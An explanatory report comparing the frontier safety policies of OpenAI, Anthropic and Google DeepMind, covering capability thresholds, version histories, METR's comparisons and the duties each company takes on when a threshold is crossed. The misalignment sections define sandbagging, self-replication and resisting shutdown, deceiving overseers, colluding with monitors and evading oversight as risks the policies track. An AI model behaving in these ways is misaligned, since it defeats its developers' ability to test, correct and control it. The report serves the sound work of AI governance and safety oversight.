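# How OpenAI's Preparedness Framework compares with Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies

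## The three policies and the parts they have in common

A frontier safety policy is a company's published rules for testing its most capable AI models for severe risks and responding to what it finds. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon, or run cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by itself. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has a Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). The companies wrote all three voluntarily and rewrite them fairly often.

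### The if-then idea

The core of these policies is a conditional promise that if a model can do X, protections Y must be in place. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by someone who helped develop the idea, adds that if the company cannot get Y ready in time, it will delay releasing the model or stop developing it.

In the primer's example, a model could coach a malicious beginner well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The company may then offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting that advice. It may also store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The second condition matters because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing,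 however reliable its refusals were. A company that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

It is hard to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability. The ideal experiment would be to give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they produced a weapon, but nobody can run it. Testers instead use easier tasks, such as questions about biology or laboratory work with a harmless substitute. A model that fails these probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that passes may or may not have it. Some companies therefore leave a buffer and act when tests suggest that the ability is near, before anyone has shown that the model has it.

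The idea for these policies came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals. METR published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's first RSP took effect, though it had already been consulting with "several parties" about such policies. METR asked developers to state which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe and which protections they were relying on in the meantime. It also asked them to explain how they would catch early warning signs, whether they were prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check that they kept their word.

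METR argued that people who disagree about AI risk could all accept the scheme. Those who expect danger soon would get a pause if tests revealed it, and those who think the worry is overblown would lose little beyond the cost of testing. This depends on good tests, and METR admitted that the science was very new. It also expected voluntary promises to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation.

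METR's proposal also included an escape clause. METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while careless ones carried on, so it suggested that a developer could keep scaling if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptable and had exhausted other options. The developer would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic gave a similar worry about rivals as its reason for rewriting its policy in 2026.

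The three companies' first policies followed the if-then formula to different degrees. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, OpenAI scored each model's risk after safeguards, and allowed release only at "medium" or below and further development only at "high" or below. Anthropic used numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter protections than the last. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capability levels and a range of protections, but had not yet decided which protections each level required.

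### Versions and dates

OpenAI (2023) introduced its framework as "a living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase for its policy. Because the policies change, any comparison has to start by identifying the versions it covers. Anthropic (2026) and Google DeepMind each keep a version history online. METR's *Published company policies* collects the texts and warns that listing a policy does not mean endorsing it.

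| Policy | Earlier versions | In force |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 December 2023) | **Version 2 (15 April 2025)** |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 September 2023); 2.0 (15 October 2024); 2.1 (31 March 2025); 2.2 (14 May 2025); 3.0 (24 February 2026); 3.1 (2 April 2026); 3.2 (29 April 2026); 3.3 (26 May 2026) | **3.4 (8 July 2026)** |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024); 2.0 (4 February 2025); 3.0 (22 September 2025) | **3.1 (17 April 2026)** |

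The number of versions is a poor guide to how much a policy has changed. Anthropic's version 2.2 amended one footnote, about which insiders its security standard had to guard against, while version 3.0 was a comprehensive rewrite. Version 3.1 mostly clarified wording, and 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI has published only two versions, but the second thoroughly reorganised the first. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes new criteria for choosing which risks to track and a reduction to two risk levels, High and Critical.

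OpenAI's text is the one most likely to change soon. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached its highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI was still using the old version on 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, which rated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. No successor appears among the newest entries on OpenAI's safety news page, which run to 9 November 2026. Version 2 is therefore the text to compare, though anyone relying on it should first check whether a version 3 has come out.

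In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document covers some risks, such as harmful manipulation, that fall outside the Preparedness Framework's three tracked areas. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says "remains the foundation" of its approach. Anthropic similarly calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, its voluntary framework and leaves legal requirements that go beyond it to separate documents.

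Having a safety policy of this kind is no longer entirely optional. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they set and assess capability thresholds. The law as a whole applies to any developer that has begun training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

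### METR's nine common elements

METR has also done the most systematic comparison of the policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published in August 2024, covered those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and identified eight themes that all three shared. For each theme, it gave a short explanation and quoted the relevant passages side by side, with page numbers.

METR updated the document that November and again in March 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the December 2025 edition, covers twelve policies, up from three. Much of the growth followed the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish such policies; four more joined later. The eight themes became nine elements because METR now treats halting development and halting deployment separately. The edition also places the matching passages from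 California's law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI next to excerpts from the companies' policies.

The December edition opens with a count of how many of the twelve policies contain each element:

| Element | What it means | Policies with it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new protections | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
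| Model weight security | Measures to keep outsiders from getting the weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access and model behaviour that prevent misuse | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | A commitment to hold back a model whose protections are not ready | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | A commitment to stop building the model in the same situation | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
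| Full capability elicitation | Testing hard enough not to underestimate the model | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When the company tests, and how often | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | Oversight, inside and outside the company, of whether it follows the policy | 12 | None |
| Updating over time | A process for revising the policy | 12 | None |

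OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all nine, as do Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Amazon lacks only the commitment to halt development, while Cohere has four. The count therefore helps identify a thin policy, but it doesn't help rank OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Three elements appear in every policy, and a company can promise two of them, accountability and updating, without giving up much. Full elicitation is the rarest element, and leaving it out can make the others ineffective. A model may look harmless in a test and then show a dangerous skill once someone prompts it better, gives it tools or trains it a little further. A company that doesn't test thoroughly may never find that a model has crossed a threshold, however carefully it defined the threshold.

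### What the counts leave out

METR recorded whether an element was present but did not grade its strength, and it warns in its introduction that some of the policies differ substantially. For example, it gives xAI the same credit as OpenAI for capability thresholds. In the passages METR quotes, xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", while OpenAI states without qualification that it does not deploy a model at the High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. In the first edition, METR gave Google DeepMind similar credit for protections that the company had not yet matched to its capability levels.

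OpenAI's version 2 includes every element METR counts, but it still has gaps. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, finds the new structure more sensible than the old one and welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company. It also objects that the sections on safeguards generally leave out how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". METR's count shows only that those sections are present. The objection is fair, since two companies could both promise "robust" safeguards and accept very different evidence that they had them.

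The December 2025 table is also partly out of date. METR based it on version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, version 2.2 of the RSP and version 3.0 of the FSF. Anthropic replaced its policy eleven weeks after the table came out, and Google DeepMind replaced its own in April 2026, so only the OpenAI entry still describes a policy in force.

Anthropic's entry needs the most care because its policy has changed since METR quoted it. The quoted passage paired each capability threshold with "Required Safeguards". Version 3.4 still has thresholds, but it separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that earlier versions had included a commitment to pause if adequate protections were not ready. It is therefore doubtful whether Anthropic would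 still count towards the eight policies with conditions for halting development, and the old figure is not a reliable description of its current policy.

METR has not redone the count since the December 2025 edition, which was still the latest in the list of updates on its website in late November 2026. During 2026 METR worked more on individual companies. It reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and later did the same at OpenAI, finding new vulnerabilities at both. Google DeepMind does not appear in any of the year's entries, so there is less outside evidence of this kind about how its policy works in practice.

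Such reviews can show how a company applies its own threshold to a real model, which a comparison of texts cannot. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is the clearest case so far. METR had access to a private version of the report and other internal data, while Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from the review. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

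## Comparing the capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes an ability that could lead to serious harm. Of the three companies, only OpenAI gives figures for how much harm it has in mind. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the gravest dangers AI could pose, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and does not quantify it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current text of Google DeepMind's policy, has thresholds for "severe" harm and a newer, lower set for harm that is "significant" but not severe, though Google defines neither word.

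OpenAI's threshold is lower than Anthropic's, and easier to apply than Anthropic's or Google's. For example, OpenAI would count a cyberattack that did $300 billion of damage and killed nobody as severe harm. Anthropic could reasonably decide not to count it, since it might fall well short of destabilising global systems, and nobody outside Google could say how Google would class it.

### How OpenAI chooses what to track

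A large enough harm does not by itself put a risk on OpenAI's list. OpenAI makes a risk area a Tracked Category, with thresholds and regular testing, only if it passes five tests:

1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm could reach the scale described above.
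4. **Net new:** without frontier AI, the same people could not cause the same harm at that scale and cost, using tools available in about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it is bound to follow because no feasible measure could remedy it.

The fifth test narrows the scope considerably because it excludes harms that build up slowly while society still has time to respond. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets each Critical Capability Level (CCL) at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one of them. Anthropic leaves its criteria for choosing threats to its Risk Reports.

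### The thresholds side by side

The table paraphrases the thresholds in the three current policies. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and "uplift" means the extra help a model gives to an attacker. A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
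|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | **High:** gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with tools and equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention | **Non-novel weapons:** significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. **Novel weapons:** substitutes for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | **CBRN uplift level 1:** helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. **CBRN uplift TCL:** helps the same actors enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm |
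| Cyberattack | **High:** removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. **Critical:** develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal | No threshold | **Cyber uplift level 1:** helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
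| AI research done by AI | **High:** has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. **Critical:** is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in one fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | **Automated R&D:** could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation | **ML R&D acceleration level 1:** has helped to speed up AI progress substantially from historical rates. **ML R&D automation level 1:** can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |
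| Misalignment | No threshold; four related Research Categories | **High-stakes settings:** has enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier | **Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL:** understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control |
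| Manipulation | No threshold since April 2025 | No threshold | **Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory):** can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, adding expected harm on a severe scale |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold; a Research Category | No threshold | Covered by the CBRN thresholds |

The companies agree most closely about a model that could coach an amateur in making a known biological or chemical weapon. They differ more at the upper level. OpenAI would rate a model Critical if it could run an automated laboratory and make a known, regulated pathogen without human help. That ability would not meet Anthropic's upper threshold, which concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind a model that could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists for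 a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Google has no higher CCL for these weapons.

The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. All three baselines stay fixed as public models improve. If they moved, each new model might seem to add little to what people could already do, even as the total danger grew.

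### Gaps in the table

The most surprising gap in the table is Anthropic's lack of a threshold for cyberattacks. If an Anthropic model had the same hacking skills as Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical, those skills would not cross any threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic may still analyse the danger in a Risk Report, since the policy's list of threats is a minimum, but it has not said in advance what level of skill would require stronger protections.

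Google added its lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), in version 3.1. It defines them as the levels at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm. So far there are two, one for CBRN weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness. TCLs are easy to confuse with OpenAI's Tracked Categories, which are whole areas of risk. Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its CCLs, to warn that a model may reach a CCL before the next full assessment.

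On misalignment, OpenAI has chosen to study the problem before setting a threshold. The first Preparedness Framework had a single category called Model Autonomy. In version 2, OpenAI made AI self-improvement a Tracked Category and moved the rest of Model Autonomy into Research Categories, which have no High or Critical level for a model to reach. Four of these concern a model acting against its developers' wishes or beyond their control:

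- **Long-range autonomy:** carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.
- **Sandbagging:** behaving differently in a safety test from how it behaves in real use, so that the test misleads.
- **Autonomous replication and adaptation:** surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources.
- **Undermining safeguards:** deceiving overseers, colluding with monitoring models or sabotaging the code that constrains it.

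OpenAI says it moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication because their threat models are not yet mature enough for a Tracked Category. It promises to develop those models, improve its measurements and publish summaries where feasible. Anthropic and Google faced the same immature science but wrote thresholds that require little proof. Anthropic's applies once sabotage is plausible, and Google's applies once Google can't rule out a serious loss of control. OpenAI could have done the same. Sandbagging in particular could hide that a model had reached High in biology or cybersecurity, although OpenAI plans to use testing methods that overcome it or to assume the worst plausible score.

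OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion in 2025. OpenAI removed it from the Preparedness Framework in April, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own policy later that year. OpenAI said persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, given how it defines severe harm, and that many needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence operations and its support for state laws on tracing the origin of AI-made content.

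Critics could respond that harm can be severe without being sudden. A model that changed many people's beliefs during an election or an epidemic could gradually do great damage. Google's threshold rests on the view that manipulation could cause severe harm. OpenAI's tests also don't explain why it left persuasion out of the Research Categories, since a capability needs only the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm to qualify. Yet OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation.

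However, Google's own text partly supports OpenAI's position. Google calls its threshold exploratory and the research nascent, and accepts that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly, leaving time for social defences. OpenAI's fifth test excludes harms similar to this. Dropping persuasion as a Tracked Category is therefore consistent with OpenAI's tests, and the main disagreement is over whether a policy on severe risks should exclude slow harms at all.

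OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a Research Category for a more practical reason. Building a nuclear weapon takes classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment, and OpenAI says nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. Google keeps nuclear and radiological threats in its CBRN thresholds but has no separate wording for them. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy also had CBRN thresholds, but version 3.4 names only chemical and biological weapons.

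### A worked example: AI that speeds up AI research

All three companies worry that AI could speed up its own development until new dangers appear faster than anyone can assess them. OpenAI and Anthropic both give numbers for this threshold, so theirs can be compared directly.

One of OpenAI's two indicators for the Critical threshold is a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

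Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of progress, meaning one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, giving a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two normal years multiply to 81-fold (nine times nine), so doubling the rate means reaching 81-fold in one year, rather than 18-fold.

The next table puts the two on one scale by assuming that they share a baseline:

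| Speed of progress | Time for a 20-week step | Effective scaleup in a year | Anthropic's doubling | OpenAI's one-fifth time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 weeks | 9-fold | No | No |
| 2 times | 10 weeks | 81-fold | Yes | No |
| 3 times | about 7 weeks | 729-fold | Yes | No |
| 5 times | 4 weeks | 59,049-fold | Yes | Yes, if sustained |

A doubling in the speed of progress is fast enough for Anthropic's threshold but far short of OpenAI's indicator. Anthropic also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff or computing power, and that continuing the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic clarified in version 3.4 that it would not count the threshold as met if AI tools were helping enormously but other factors were slowing research down, so that overall progress stayed level. It admits that the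 threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

OpenAI could also rate a model Critical even if progress were slower, provided the model was a "superhuman research-scientist agent". OpenAI treats this as the leading indicator (an early sign) and the fivefold speedup as the lagging one. It does not say how it would recognise superhuman research, so this rating would depend heavily on judgement. Anthropic's comparable test is somewhat more concrete, since its models would have to replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost.

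Google gives no number for its acceleration level and says only that AI progress must have sped up "substantially". A doubling in speed would probably meet Google's level too, provided that Google's models had helped to cause it. Google says it may use information about its own research progress, as well as tests of the model, to judge whether the level has been met.

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling each researcher's output. In Anthropic's example, if computing power still grows threefold in a year, an 81-fold scaleup needs a 27-fold gain in algorithms, which is three normal years' worth. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that progress in algorithms would have to speed up by about two to three times. She assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally,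 so speeding up only the labour requires the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine times. She settles on a labour speedup of about ten times because good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, though it is close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic staff informally report. If it is even roughly right, a company whose progress had doubled would probably have passed OpenAI's High threshold (a good engineering assistant for every researcher) some time earlier. Anthropic's doubling threshold therefore falls in the wide gap between OpenAI's two levels.

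### Anthropic crosses its own line

The comparison began to matter in practice in November 2026, after METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3, and it guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

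The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result depends on which models METR counts. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. It adds that someone looking only at public models could see one sudden jump and no lasting change in pace.

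METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot weigh it. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could speed up its competitors.

METR's doubling also differs somewhat from the doubling in Anthropic's policy. METR compared recent progress with progress over a fixed period, which some accounts shorten. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes a comparison with a year earlier, and Cotra gives the baseline as the previous twelve months. Anthropic's policy instead requires double the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations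 of models.

The difference could raise or lower the multiple. If Anthropic's fastest stretch without much AI help was 20 percent faster than the average for METR's period, METR's 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. If AI was already speeding up the work by 2025, METR's baseline is too fast and the true multiple could be higher. The policy also concerns AI capabilities as a whole, whereas METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, where AI is easiest to test and may be improving fastest. Cotra nevertheless read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

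Four days after her essay, on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though on different grounds. The announcement came in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In an amendment of 2 November, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible, since the policy allows Anthropic to count expected as well as observed acceleration.

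The same facts would not have met OpenAI's speed indicator. Even at three times the old rate, the top of METR's range, a 20-week step would take almost seven weeks. A forecast alone could not meet that indicator or Google's acceleration level either, because both describe a speedup that has already happened. A good argument for Anthropic's approach is that by the time faster progress shows up in benchmarks, the research behind it is over, so a company that waits for proof may act too late. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast. Zinner points out that Anthropic does not specify in its filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

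## Comparing what each company must do when a threshold is crossed

When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research, it took on new security, monitoring and reporting duties but did not have to pause. OpenAI promises to halt development of a model that reaches Critical, its upper threshold. Google's policy has no comparable requirement to stop. The table lists the main duties, from protecting model weights to stopping work.

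| Duty | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights | At High, follow a list of required security practices | Keep or improve the current ASL-3 security controls | Reach security level 2+, 3 or 4, depending on the threshold, or another level that Google judges adequate |
| Before release | At High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, have safeguards against misuse | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | Bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level; at a CCL, support this with a safety case |
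| During development | At High in cybersecurity, have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use; at Critical, have safeguards throughout development | Report on risky internal models; at the AI-research threshold, log and analyse all critical development work | Secure the weights; for AI-research and stealth levels, also control high-risk internal use |
| Stop | At Critical, halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | No explicit order to halt in the rules on acceptable risk |

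### Security, release and internal use

OpenAI applies one security standard to every model rated High. The standard is a list of practices, such as layered defences, multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. OpenAI does not say how capable an attacker these practices must keep out.

Google recommends security levels using a scale from RAND, an American research institute, on which higher levels protect against stronger attackers. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that reach its weapons, cyber or manipulation CCLs. This is RAND's second level with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress. It recommends level 4 for a model that can do a research team's work, because a thief with enough computing power could use it to build far more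 dangerous models.

Neither Google nor Anthropic firmly commits to these levels. Google can accept weaker security if it considers that adequate, for instance because it matches the protection of similar models elsewhere. It also recognises that states might want to steal a model with strong hacking skills, but keeps the cyber recommendation at 2+ because it thinks tighter security would hold back innovation too much. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its current security. For novel weapons and automated research, it recommends roughly RAND level 4 to the whole industry but doesn't promise to reach that level alone.

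OpenAI may release a model rated High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its staff write a Safeguards Report that identifies each way the harm could happen, matches it to safeguards, and estimates how well they work and how much risk remains. Google makes a similar assessment and, when a model reaches a CCL, adds a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's plan for chemical and biological weapons is more concrete. The company will screen for dangerous requests and answers with programs at least as robust as its first ones, control which trusted users are exempt, and keep looking for ways around the screening.

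OpenAI's duties at High also cover internal use of its models. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments over GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). The complaint concerned safeguards against misalignment during large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that it needed these only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. The Midas Project has the better reading, because the framework mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk but does not make it a condition of the duty.

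### The condition for stopping

OpenAI has the plainest rule. When a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It must also have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The framework's appendix describes safeguards and security controls only for High, so OpenAI would have to write the Critical standard before it could resume development. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

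Google instead lists conditions under which it will consider a model's risk acceptable. A model that does not meet them presumably should not proceed, but Google does not say in these rules that it would stop work or what would allow work to resume. In its December 2025 count, METR nevertheless credited the previous version of Google's policy with conditions for halting development.

Most of Google's conditions do not apply to further development. Google could keep training a model with severe cyber capabilities before its safeguards against misuse were ready, as long as it considered the weights secure.

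### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. GovAI recounts that it also promised to pause if it could not. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic replaced that commitment with plans it expects to achieve regardless of what other companies do, and with industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

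Anthropic's reason is a collective-action problem. The danger to society comes from all advanced models together, and no company controls the others. If one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

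But every company can say the same about the others, and if they all do, none will stop. A promise to pause also matters most under competitive pressure, which is when Anthropic now wants to be free of it. Still, if a company doubts it could keep such a promise, it is better to admit that than to break the promise later. GovAI's assessment of the new version was mixed.

Anthropic's argument is a good one against always pausing unilaterally, but it justifies a smaller change than the one Anthropic made. METR's original 2023 proposal kept the pause as the default and treated competition as an exception that a developer had to declare. Anthropic could have added a similar exception to its old policy. Instead, it made continuing the default and listed the situations in which it would delay.

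Anthropic is still bound mostly to explain its decisions. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In each report, it must estimate the risk that remains after mitigations and say whether the benefits justify it. It must also disclose when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If it departs from a protection it has described, it must track and report the change.

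Anthropic must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments", though it will try not to lower them just because it is failing to meet them.

The AI-research threshold adds the most demanding duties. Once it is met, Anthropic must:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers;
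- log all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by studying their internal workings;
- make its own testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined;
- publish its progress on all of this in Risk Reports, with review by at least one qualified outside party.

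None of these is a pause, and the policy sets no deadlines for them. It is also unclear how far Anthropic's November declaration changed its other duties. A model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable", which makes Anthropic's promises about competitors apply. But Anthropic based the declaration partly on future models, so it may not yet have a highly capable one.

### When a rival is less careful

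If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards in that area on four conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms what the rival has done.
2. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It stays more protective than the rival and shares information to prove it.

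OpenAI also has a less formal way to take other companies' models into account. Its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which advises leadership on safeguards, considers the baseline risk from those models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not have to announce that the group has done so.

Google has no separate clause for rivals' models and considers them in its ordinary assessment. If another public model is similarly capable and has few protections, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. Its rules on acceptable risk do not require it to stay ahead of the rival or to tell the public that it relied on the comparison.

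Appendix A of Anthropic's policy makes some of the company's commitments depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong protections and its own are worse. If a single competitor adopts a much better protection at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

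These promises do not cover what may be the most likely case, in which several companies have highly capable models at about the same time and at least one of them is careless. In that case Anthropic has no duty to delay, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. If it judges the industry's risk high and justifies continuing largely by comparison with rivals, it must explain the comparison in its Risk Report. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, and the decision needs approval from above the chief executive.

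If a rival released a model without safeguards that could coach novices in making a known biological weapon, for example, Google could treat this as a reason to accept weaker protections of its own. OpenAI could relax its protections if it met the four conditions. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what others do. Its promise is the firmest here because it promised only what it already expects to achieve.

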